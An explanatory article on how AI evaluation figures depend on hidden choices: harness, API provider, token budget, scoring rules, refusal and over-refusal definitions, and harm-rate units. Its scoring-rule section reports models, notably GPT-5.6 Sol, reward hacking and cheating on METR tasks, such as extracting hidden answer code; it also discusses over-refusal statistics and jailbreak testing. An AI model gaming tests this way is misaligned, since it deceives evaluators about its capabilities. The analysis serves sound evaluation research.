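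*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) expresses this difference between two kinds of chance as a difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. As the invented model shows, the best estimate of both may be 77%, but the uncertainty differs.

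| Quantity | Standard error after one run | After ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |

Repeated runs average out the model's inconsistency, so they soon give a precise estimate of its score on these 200 questions, but they don't show how it would do on other questions. Even unlimited runs would leave the second error at about 2.3 points, and only more questions could reduce it further.

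The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, describes an analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A purchaser who wants to know which model is better at science in general should then treat them as tied, even though one is reliably better on the test. If a metric is defined only as "accuracy", the purchaser can't tell which kind was measured. The invented laboratory faced the same choice when it had to decide whether its refusal rate covered 200 named requests or the kind of request that its customers send.

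The usual formulas for generalized accuracy also assume that the questions are a random sample from a larger population. But benchmark writers often select questions for difficulty or quality, so that population may be hard to describe.

NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which are related to the Rasch model and estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. They require more assumptions but can narrow the uncertainty and show patterns that an average hides. For example, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of reasoning problems, one using small tables of data and the other testing whether arguments were valid. The AI models were more consistent on each question in the table group than in the argument group, but their scores varied more from question to question.

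Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. In his example with fictional models, the standard error is about 3 points on a test of 164 questions and 0.7 points on a test of 5,000. But the standard error measures only random variation. A larger test doesn't remove the effect of a different harness, and may make that effect easier to see.

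### Harness

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from public code repositories. A model works as an agent, reading and editing files, and automated tests check its fix. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness, which it calls a scaffold, changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 problems, the 95% margin on a difference between two scores is at most about 6 points, even before accounting for both runs using the same problems. But "up to" means these were the largest differences, so a typical change of harness probably matters less.

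Epoch AI found that the effect was particularly large for weaker models. A new harness may therefore raise two models' scores and also change the gap between them, so adding a constant to old results cannot convert them to new ones.

Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*. It runs only the 484 problems that it has validated on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI once reported results on 477. A model that solves 70% of the 477 would score about 67% on the full set of 500 if it failed the other 23 problems, or 71% if it solved them all.

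A single feature of a harness can change a score. GPT-5.5 performed better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills, when the harness used compaction, which preserves the information a task needs as the interaction gets longer. OpenAI concluded that a harness without compaction would understate what some models can do. An evaluator who added compaction partway through a series of evaluations could record a gain even if the model had not changed.

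### Access to the model

Evaluators usually access a model through an API run by its developer or another company. Epoch AI found that the choice of provider matters most for open models, which many companies host. It ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs for each. Every model's scores varied by provider. Providers served newer models such as GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established ones such as Qwen3.

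A provider could score low without hosting a less knowledgeable model. Some providers returned errors because they limited the number of requests, and others sent empty or incomplete answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a provider's model gets 80% of its completed answers right but half the requests fail even after retries, its score is 40%.

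Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers specifically to test providers. For the scores on its public website, it tries to remove all such failures before reporting a result. Each policy suits its purpose, because a failed request affects a customer, while a researcher studying the model's knowledge would want to exclude it. But if half the requests fail and the model answers 80% of the rest correctly, an evaluator who doesn't record which policy applied could publish the model's accuracy as either 80% or 40%.

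Some faults are harder to notice. For gpt-oss accessed through an intermediary, Amazon's hosting service didn't receive the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. An evaluator could have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help on GPQA Diamond, when the test had never varied the amount of reasoning. The interface can also affect scores. MiniMax, another developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

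### Budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. It gave the models different budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Performance rose steadily each time AISI multiplied the budget, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%.

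The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain, though a reader could easily mistake it for percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the company attack with 10 million tokens. A rise of 59 percentage points would have added 19 steps, for an average of nearly 29, but the best single run completed only 22. A relative gain of 59% would take the average to about 15.6.

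A small token budget reduces some scores more than others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that tasks which take people longer also tend to require more tokens from an agent, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. This particularly affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability (80% for AISI's cybersecurity tasks), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

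The budget also affected the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of additional tokens. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, based on tests with the smaller cap. A 60% steeper slope would shorten that to under three months, though the two estimates cover different periods. A fixed budget makes a series consistent, but the series may not show how fast models are improving when they have the resources they need.

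AISI explained that without the low cap, models succeeded so often on its narrow test suite that it couldn't calculate time horizons. Capped results understate what models can do, but they stay measurable and comparable. That is a good reason to keep publishing them, as long as readers know that they describe performance under a cap.

Larger token budgets raise scores on only some benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, using the same basic harness and budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on a mathematics test and a test of computer terminal work. On HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the benchmark's usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can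 check its own work, for example by running code.

Part of the improvement came from changing the rules for submitting an answer. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task. In one condition it received no indication of whether an answer was right. In the other it learned the result each time, and the run ended when it succeeded. The second condition measures whether a model can eventually find the answer with the help of a perfect checker, which is different from whether it can answer correctly once. (For one benchmark they removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could otherwise solve just by trying every option.)

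The mathematics test used only 12 problems, so each was worth more than 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues warn against comparing their scores on the five benchmarks with published ones, because they both selected a subset of tasks and raised the budget.

### Scoring rule

An evaluator can also change a score after the model has finished. METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks, tests whether agents gain credit by reward hacking, for example by exploiting a bug in the test environment instead of solving the task. GPT-5.4's successes initially implied a 50% time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of them came from reward hacking. Once METR excluded those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

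The difference was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task forbids. Its standard method counts each attempt to cheat as a failure.

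Suppose an evaluator has ten tasks at each of four lengths: 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. A model honestly solves 8, 6, 4 and 2 of them, respectively, and cheats on two of the 8-hour tasks and two of the 16-hour tasks. The evaluator fits a logistic curve to describe how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The table gives the result for this invented example under three scoring rules, alongside METR's estimates for Sol.

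| Treatment of cheating attempts | Invented model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 6.6 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 10.1 hours | Over 270 hours | – |

Only four of the invented model's 40 results changed, but its horizon nearly doubled because all four were on long tasks. METR had a more serious version of this problem because discarding Sol's cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains why the interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

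Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the work within the rules, and may understate its ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding them overstates its ability.

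Whichever rule an evaluator chooses, it can only penalise the cheating it detects. METR also thinks that a harness's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

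### When several organisations report the same test

In most of these comparisons, one organisation deliberately varied the setup. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead audited published scores from different organisations, as part of developing a format for reporting them. It collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from 30 organisations. Many came through the shared repository described in *Every Eval Ever*, and others came from public leaderboards. Software then matched different names for the same model or benchmark.

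For each combination of model, benchmark and metric with scores from more than one party, the audit subtracted the lowest score from the highest. It flagged the scores as divergent if the difference exceeded 5% of the metric's full range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, this is 5 percentage points, so scores of 70% and 76% would count as divergent.

For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second score to check it against. In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where several organisations had scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the threshold.

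Reuel and colleagues also found that only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with reports from multiple parties, or roughly 65 of about 900, diverged on any metric. This figure is probably much lower than 51.9% because most of the pairs lacked two scores on the same metric and so could not diverge. If so, 51.9% better describes the cases where scores could be compared, but it rests on only 181 groups.

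The threshold makes no allowance for chance. On a 30-question exam, getting two more questions right raises a score by 6.7 points, so two evaluators with identical setups could easily get scores that differ by more than the threshold. On a 5,000-question test, a 5-point gap would be far outside sampling error. The threshold can also leave out important differences near the top of a scale. Scores of 95.5% and 99.5% are only 4 points apart, but the first means nine times as many errors.

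Selection bias could make the 51.9% too high or too low. A prominent model is more likely to have scores from several organisations, and an evaluator may have more reason to publish a result that contradicts the developer's than one that confirms it. This would make divergence look more common than it is. But if one leaderboard copies its scores from another source, two entries will agree even though nobody repeated the test. The collection also contains only what contributors submitted or software gathered, and it overrepresents leading models and English-language tests. The figure therefore doesn't show how often a randomly chosen score would move by 5 points if another organisation repeated the evaluation.

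Mistakes in matching names could also create false disagreements, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge for benchmarks. In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on a knowledge test according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these may be scores for two different models. The audit is also ambiguous about what counts as a "party". Its formula defines a party by its relationship to the developer, which would put these two outside evaluators in the same category, but the reported findings treat them as separate organisations.

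Some disagreements are still too large to dismiss as chance. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on a 500-question mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. To find out why, a reader would need to know how each organisation ran the test, and that information is usually missing. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the audit, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature or maximum answer length. Where outside evaluators and developers had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none.

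## What does a refusal rate count?

Unlike a maths benchmark, a refusal rate has no answer key until someone decides which requests a model should decline and what counts as declining. The rate depends on six choices: which requests go into the denominator; whose policy determines which of them the model may answer; how partial answers, warnings and safe redirections count; whether a block by a separate filter counts; how the evaluator handles retries and longer conversations; and who grades the responses.

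### One set of responses, several rates

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests, of which its policy allows 800 and disallows 200. A grader sorts the responses into three groups.

| | Fully refused | Partly refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 disallowed requests | 170 | 20 | 10 |
| 800 allowed requests | 24 | 40 | 736 |

A model partly refuses a request when it withholds some of what the user asked for and supplies the rest. The developer can count these 60 responses as answers, count them as refusals, or leave them out of the calculation.

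| Treatment of partial refusals | Overall refusal rate | Over-refusal | Disallowed requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as answers | 19.4% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| Count as refusals | 25.4% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Leave out | 20.6% | 3.2% | 5.6% |

*onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, uses the last method. Its refusal rate omits partial disclosures, in which a model reveals some of the relevant chemistry before it refuses or the provider's safety system cuts it off. An appendix reports them separately.

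A developer can count partial refusals as refusals when the request is disallowed and as answers when it is allowed. It could then report that the model answered 5% of disallowed requests and over-refused 3% of allowed ones. A critic who makes the opposite choices would get 15% and 8% from the same responses. The critic's choices can be reasonable, because half a recipe for a poison may be the dangerous half, and half an answer to a legitimate question may be useless. But a partial answer can also be what the policy calls for, such as an explanation of how a poison affects the body without the recipe. To tell these cases apart, the grader has to record what each response gave and withheld.

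The overall rate also depends heavily on the mix of requests. If disallowed requests made up 2% of the total instead of 20%, and the model behaved exactly as before, the rate of full refusals would be

0.02 × 85% + 0.98 × 3% = 4.6%

instead of 19.4%. The other two rates would stay the same because each has its own denominator, but they still depend on how difficult the requests in each group are. OpenAI deliberately builds its disallowed-content tests around the hardest cases, according to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, and checks for other problems on a sample that resembles real traffic. A refusal rate from the hard cases tells a typical customer little about how often the model will turn them away.

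### What counts as declining

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, five times each. Three language models rated each response on a five-level scale. Full compliance accounted for 52.8% of responses, partial compliance for 15.8%, indirect refusal (deflecting or answering a different question) for 1.1%, direct refusal for 29.1%, and non-responsive output for 1.3%. The refusal rate is 30.2% if it counts direct and indirect refusals, 31.5% if it also counts non-responsive output, and 47.3% if it counts partial compliance as well.

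The headline metric also changes within the paper. The methods section defines it as direct refusals plus non-responsive outputs, while the results section uses direct plus indirect refusals. The two definitions give almost the same overall figure, 30.4% and 30.2%, because indirect refusals and non-responsive outputs happened to be about equally rare. The gap could be larger for a single model. The benchmark's frozen prompts, numbered rubric and written policy on version changes did not prevent this inconsistency. The rubric defines the five labels, but the metric also needs a definition of which labels count as refusals.

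The scale has no category for a complete answer with a safety warning attached. Full compliance means answering without hedging, and partial compliance means leaving out something substantive, so each judge has to decide how to classify such an answer.

Models also decline for different reasons. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* separates safety refusals from abstention, where the model lacks reliable evidence, and from deferral, where a human official has to decide. It also describes another benchmark called RefusalBench, by Muhamed and colleagues, which tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they are given are flawed. A model could do well on one RefusalBench and badly on the other, and a reader who saw only the name would not know which kind of refusal was scored.

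Outright refusals may become a poorer guide to a model's caution as training changes. In 2025 OpenAI described a method called safe-completion training, which rewards a model for helping as much as it safely can instead of just choosing between answering and refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of tests under that name. A model trained this way may refuse less often than its predecessor without revealing anything more dangerous.

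The opposite mistake is to treat every response that isn't a refusal as harmful. The 2024 StrongREJECT paper, which tested jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), found that this overstated how often the attacks worked, because some responses contained little useful information. Estimating exposure to harm from a refusal rate therefore requires knowing what the answers contained and who received them.

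### Filters, retries and conversations

A refusal rate can depend on whether requests blocked by external filters count as refusals, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several variants of the model with different safeguards. An early variant without the external classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A refusal rate for the complete system would have been the same before and after this update, so it would have hidden the model's weakness. From a rate for the model alone, a reader could have wrongly concluded that customers could get answers that the filters blocked. Evaluators therefore need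 both rates, under different names.

Weidener and colleagues count a filter's block as a direct refusal. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a filter. They also tested five models on 36 of the main prompts with four other system prompts (standing instructions to the model). The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. They conclude that Anthropic's high refusal rates mostly reflect the service through which they accessed the models.

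When the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 responds instead, and Opus 5 does the same for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The user may therefore still get a complete answer to a blocked request. A definition of refusal rate has to specify whether it counts every request blocked on the first model or only those that end in a refusal to the user.

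Anthropic's published figures for these blocks also use different units. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If sessions average 20 requests, and one session in 20 has a single block, the safeguards block only 0.25% of requests. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. A fall in the number of blocks shows that the safeguards became more permissive only if users sent similar requests in both periods.

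Retries can make an even larger difference. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of refusing a request on each of five independent attempts. Averaging the attempts gives a refusal rate of 85%. Counting the request as refused if the model refuses at least three times gives 97%, and requiring all five refusals gives 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Real models probably refuse some requests every time and others rarely, which would bring the three figures closer together.

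In longer conversations, the refusal rate also depends on whether it counts requests or whole conversations. In the door-in-the-face persuasion technique, someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. If a model refuses the large request and grants the small one, its refusal rate is 50% per request, but it could be 0% or 100% per conversation. Anthropic reports results for single requests and conversations separately for Opus 5.5. In conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

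### How well graders agree

Studies of refusal graders usually report the share of responses on which a grader matches human judgement, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a language model's labels matched those of human coders on 95 of 100 responses. The coders judged 77 of the 100 non-compliant. Two graders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time, so κ is (0.95 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.86.

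*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic graders with three human annotators. A program that looks for typical refusal phrases matched the human consensus on 90.0% of responses (κ = 0.80), and WildGuard, a trained classifier, matched it on 96.3% (κ = 0.93). But the comparison covered only responses on which the annotators agreed, so it probably excluded the hardest ones.

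*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately sampled difficult cases. Two language-model judges agreed with each other on 89 of 100 responses, and with a human on 81 of those 89 (91.0%). In seven of the eight errors, the judges labelled the response a refusal and the human labelled it compliance. The judges therefore counted 66 refusals among the 89 responses, and the human counted 60.

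Language models seem less reliable at judging how good a refusal is than at recognizing one. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a judge model agreed well with people about whether a response was a refusal, but it scored the response's psychological grounding higher than both human raters did, by an average of 0.56 points for one rater and 0.94 for the other.

A grader can agree with the correct labels on most responses and still give a badly wrong over-refusal rate, because over-refusal is rare. In the worked example, the model fully refused 24 of the 800 allowed requests. If a grader finds all 24 but also mislabels 4% of the other 776 responses as refusals, it counts 55 refusals, and the over-refusal rate comes out as 6.9% instead of 3%. Yet the grader agrees with the correct labels on 96% of the 800 responses, as good as the best result above. Evaluators should therefore measure a grader's errors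 separately on allowed and disallowed requests.

Using several judges doesn't remove the problem. In Weidener and colleagues' main test, all three judges gave different labels to 2.0% of responses. They argue that this didn't affect the refusal rate, because the recorded label was almost always some kind of refusal. But in these cases they recorded the most restrictive label, so one judge's vote can make a response count as a refusal. They also used a different pair of judges for one of the 19 models, from NVIDIA, because one of the usual three was an NVIDIA model. This avoided a conflict of interest, but it means that the models weren't all graded by the same judges.

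### From XSTest to DualChem

Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023) began the practice of testing safe and unsafe prompts in pairs. Its 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, superficially resemble dangerous ones. For example, a user might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Another 200 prompts are minimally edited versions that are unsafe, such as a question about killing a person. A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe prompts but fails the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues warned that their unsafe prompts were not a comprehensive safety test, so refusing all 200 is weak evidence that a model is safe in general.

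Researchers still use XSTest, including to check graders, and no single benchmark has replaced it. OR-Bench, from 2024, has 80,000 safe prompts, far more than XSTest, and 600 toxic ones. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878, according to *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*. Reporting only refusals of harmful prompts therefore tends to reward models that refuse safe prompts too. The OR-Bench paper acknowledges that some toxic prompts may have slipped into the safe set, in which case some of the apparent over-refusals were correct.

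Scale Labs, which published the safeguards benchmark FORTRESS, points out that evaluators often test over-refusal separately from resistance to jailbreaks. A developer could then report strong resistance measured with strict filters and low over-refusal measured with loose ones, although no customer would get both. Paired prompts help only if the evaluator runs both halves of each pair on the same system.

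Later benchmarks cover specialised fields where safe and unsafe requests are harder to tell apart. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether models identify biological risks and whether they refuse. RefusalBench uses triples of prompts instead of pairs, and each triple poses the same protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target.

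Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, to score how well a model tells these tiers apart. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, refusing 94.9% of all prompts. Since the three tiers are the same size, it must have refused at least 84.7% of benign prompts, so its J was at most about 0.15.

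Youden's J is a better summary than the overall rate, but it counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct. One of these prompts is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. Weidener and colleagues describe the main prompts as legitimate research and keep the 15 prompts that models should refuse in a separate set. Under a policy that allows such research, a high J would partly measure over-refusal.

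DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026, consists entirely of questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. A process for synthesising a protein, for instance, can make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions with high risk and low benefit and to answer those with low risk and high benefit, but FedScoop reports that they found no such relationship. The models' ratings of how serious the questions were also differed significantly from the experts' ratings.

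These results suggest that the models weigh risks differently from Scale's experts, but they don't establish which questions a model ought to answer. Two experts could agree on a question's risk and benefit but disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk. Scale also withholds the questions so that developers can't train on them, which prevents outsiders from checking whether they would accept its judgements. For questions like these, evaluators could report how often a model declines at each level of risk, without calling the refusals errors.

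### Whose policy?

Measuring the share of requests a model declines doesn't require a policy on which requests it should answer. Two laboratories can run the same 600 questions with the same grader and compare how often their models decline. Measuring over-refusal does require such a policy, because someone has to decide which requests the model should have answered. Suppose two models each refuse the same 100 borderline requests. If one developer's policy allows answering all 100 and the other's forbids it, the first model has an over-refusal rate of 100% on these requests and the second has a rate of zero, even though both models behaved the same way.

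A developer that judges a model against its own policy can also improve the figures by rewriting the policy, without changing the model. In the worked example, suppose the 24 allowed requests that the model fully refused all concern one subject, and the developer decides to disallow them. The rate of full refusals then falls from 3% to zero among allowed requests and rises from 85% to 86.6% (194 of 224) among disallowed requests, so both results look better.

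Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". If Anthropic intends to block some benign requests as part of its wider safety margin, those blocks aren't false positives under this definition, although a researcher with a legitimate question would call them over-refusals.

Boundaries also move between models. OpenAI adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse, according to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports slightly more unnecessary refusals on hard prompts for the version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT. That is a real increase in over-refusal if only the model's behaviour changed. But if OpenAI's policy changed too, some prompts may have moved from allowed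 to disallowed, in which case the old and new rates count different things. The change log that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) would be a natural place to record such a move, along with any change to the test prompts or grader.

Companies also name their results differently. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate alongside over-refusal, while OpenAI tests for safe completions. A safe redirection could count as a success under either measure without being a refusal, so neither figure can substitute for a refusal rate. The two companies' figures are comparable only if they come from the same prompts, judged against the same policy.

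Several laboratories can therefore share one definition only if it includes a named and dated policy. Each laboratory could publish two over-refusal rates, one under its own policy to show how well the model follows its developer's rules, and one under a shared reference policy to allow comparison between companies. A model whose developer disagrees with the reference policy would sometimes score worse under it for behaving as intended, but publishing both rates would let readers see the disagreement instead of mistaking it for a fault in the model.

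## What does a harm rate count, and per what?

A harm rate is supposed to measure what goes wrong when a model answers instead of refusing, but people use the name for very different quantities. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, gives two figures that can't be calculated from each other. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, against 86% for an earlier model. The Journal also counted at least seven suicides linked to extended ChatGPT conversations in the previous year, although such links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths.

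### Tests, traffic and events

Between the test result and the deaths lies a third quantity, the prevalence of harmful exchanges in real use.

| | Violating responses on a test | Harmful exchanges in real use | Harmful events in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Responses that break a written standard | Messages, conversations or users that match a description of harm | Deaths, injuries, financial losses and other damage |
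| Denominator | Test prompts or simulated conversations | All messages, conversations or active users in a period | People exposed over a period, if anyone knows the number |
| Severity rule | Usually pass or fail | Often a minimum level, such as explicit signs of intent | The kind and size of the damage |
| Source of data | The evaluator's own prompts and a grader | A sample of live traffic and a classifier | Complaints, lawsuits, news reports, medical records |

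Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, distinguish a hazard, a source or situation with a potential for harm, from a harm, a negative event that leaves people worse off. By these definitions, a violating response is a hazard, since a user who receives instructions for making a weapon may ignore them, fail to follow them or use them to hurt someone.

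Most published measures assess hazards rather than harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics and defines harm as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". But most of the measures assess a model or its output, and only about a quarter assess how users interact with that output. The database search covered papers up to August 2023, so it missed most tests of current chatbots.

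### Per message, per conversation or per user

Suppose 0.05% of conversations with a chatbot are harmful, and each user has 20 conversations a week. If every conversation carries the same independent chance p of being harmful, the share of users who have at least one harmful conversation among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 1%

A developer could publish 0.05% and a critic 1%, and both would be describing the same traffic.

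But the conversations are not independent. Someone in a crisis may return to the subject every day, while most users never raise it. If every user has exactly 20 conversations, the share of users affected could range from 0.05%, if all of the affected users' conversations are harmful, to 1%, if no user has more than one harmful conversation. The formula gives a result close to the upper limit because it assumes independence, in which case the same user would rarely have two harmful conversations.

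A different equation holds however the harm clusters:

share of users affected × harmful conversations per affected user = rate per conversation × conversations per user

If affected users average five harmful conversations a week, the share affected is 0.05% × 20 / 5, or 0.2%. The developer therefore has to count users directly or measure the clustering. Converting between time periods raises the same problem. If 0.2% of a fixed group of users are affected each week, the share over four weeks is 0.2% if they are always the same people and 0.8% if they are always different people.

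Test results have this problem too. Some benchmarks score one response at a time, while others use whole conversations. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 licensed clinicians designed the 300 role plays in Mpathic's suicide benchmark, each 10 to 15 turns long. A model that fails on 1% of its responses could fail at least once in anything from 1% to 12% of twelve-turn role plays, depending on how the failures are distributed. Some failures can't be identified from a single message. OpenAI describes warning signs that are spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A classifier that reads one message at a time could miss all of these, and no formula could recover the missed cases from its results.

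### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the rates of three kinds of distress per weekly user and per message. It also reported how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. The reductions shown below for automated tests are calculated from the scores before and after the update.

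| | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in live traffic | Fall in automated tests | Fall in clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the figures in the other two columns are relative to an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians also rated challenging conversations, so their results don't contradict the larger falls elsewhere. But someone writing a headline about "the" improvement in mental health responses could choose 39% or 89%.

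The first two columns count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT made anything worse. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets an excellent answer is still in the numerator. To estimate harmful exchanges, an analyst would also need the share of these conversations that ChatGPT handled badly. OpenAI reported how much that share fell in live traffic, but not the share itself. The new model's 9% failure rate on the suicide test can't substitute for it, because OpenAI built this test from hard cases too.

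The two suicide figures also have different numerators. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit indicators and thoughts of suicide without a plan. The two psychosis figures share one description, so the equation for clustering applies to them. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, affected users would average five messages a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those signs instead occurred independently in each of the 35 messages, 0.35% of users would be affected, five times OpenAI's estimate.

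As with over-refusals, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If 500 in every million messages contain signs of suicidal intent, a classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 0.145% of all messages, when the true rate is 0.05%. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them, but one who believes the false alarm rate is 0.12% instead of 0.1% will get a corrected estimate of about 0.03%. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It also reports that clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of judgements about whether a response was desirable.

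Units can get lost when other people repeat the figures. heise online's *ChatGPT* described the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations, and the 0.05% as the part of them with concrete suicidal intentions. It then multiplied 0.15% by 800 million users and called the result 1.2 million conversations. The result is a number of people, each of whom may have many such conversations. Bentley (2026) kept the right unit but presented the 1.2 million users as a figure OpenAI had reported, although OpenAI's post gave only percentages. A head count also changes with the number of users even if the rate stays the same, so at one billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people.

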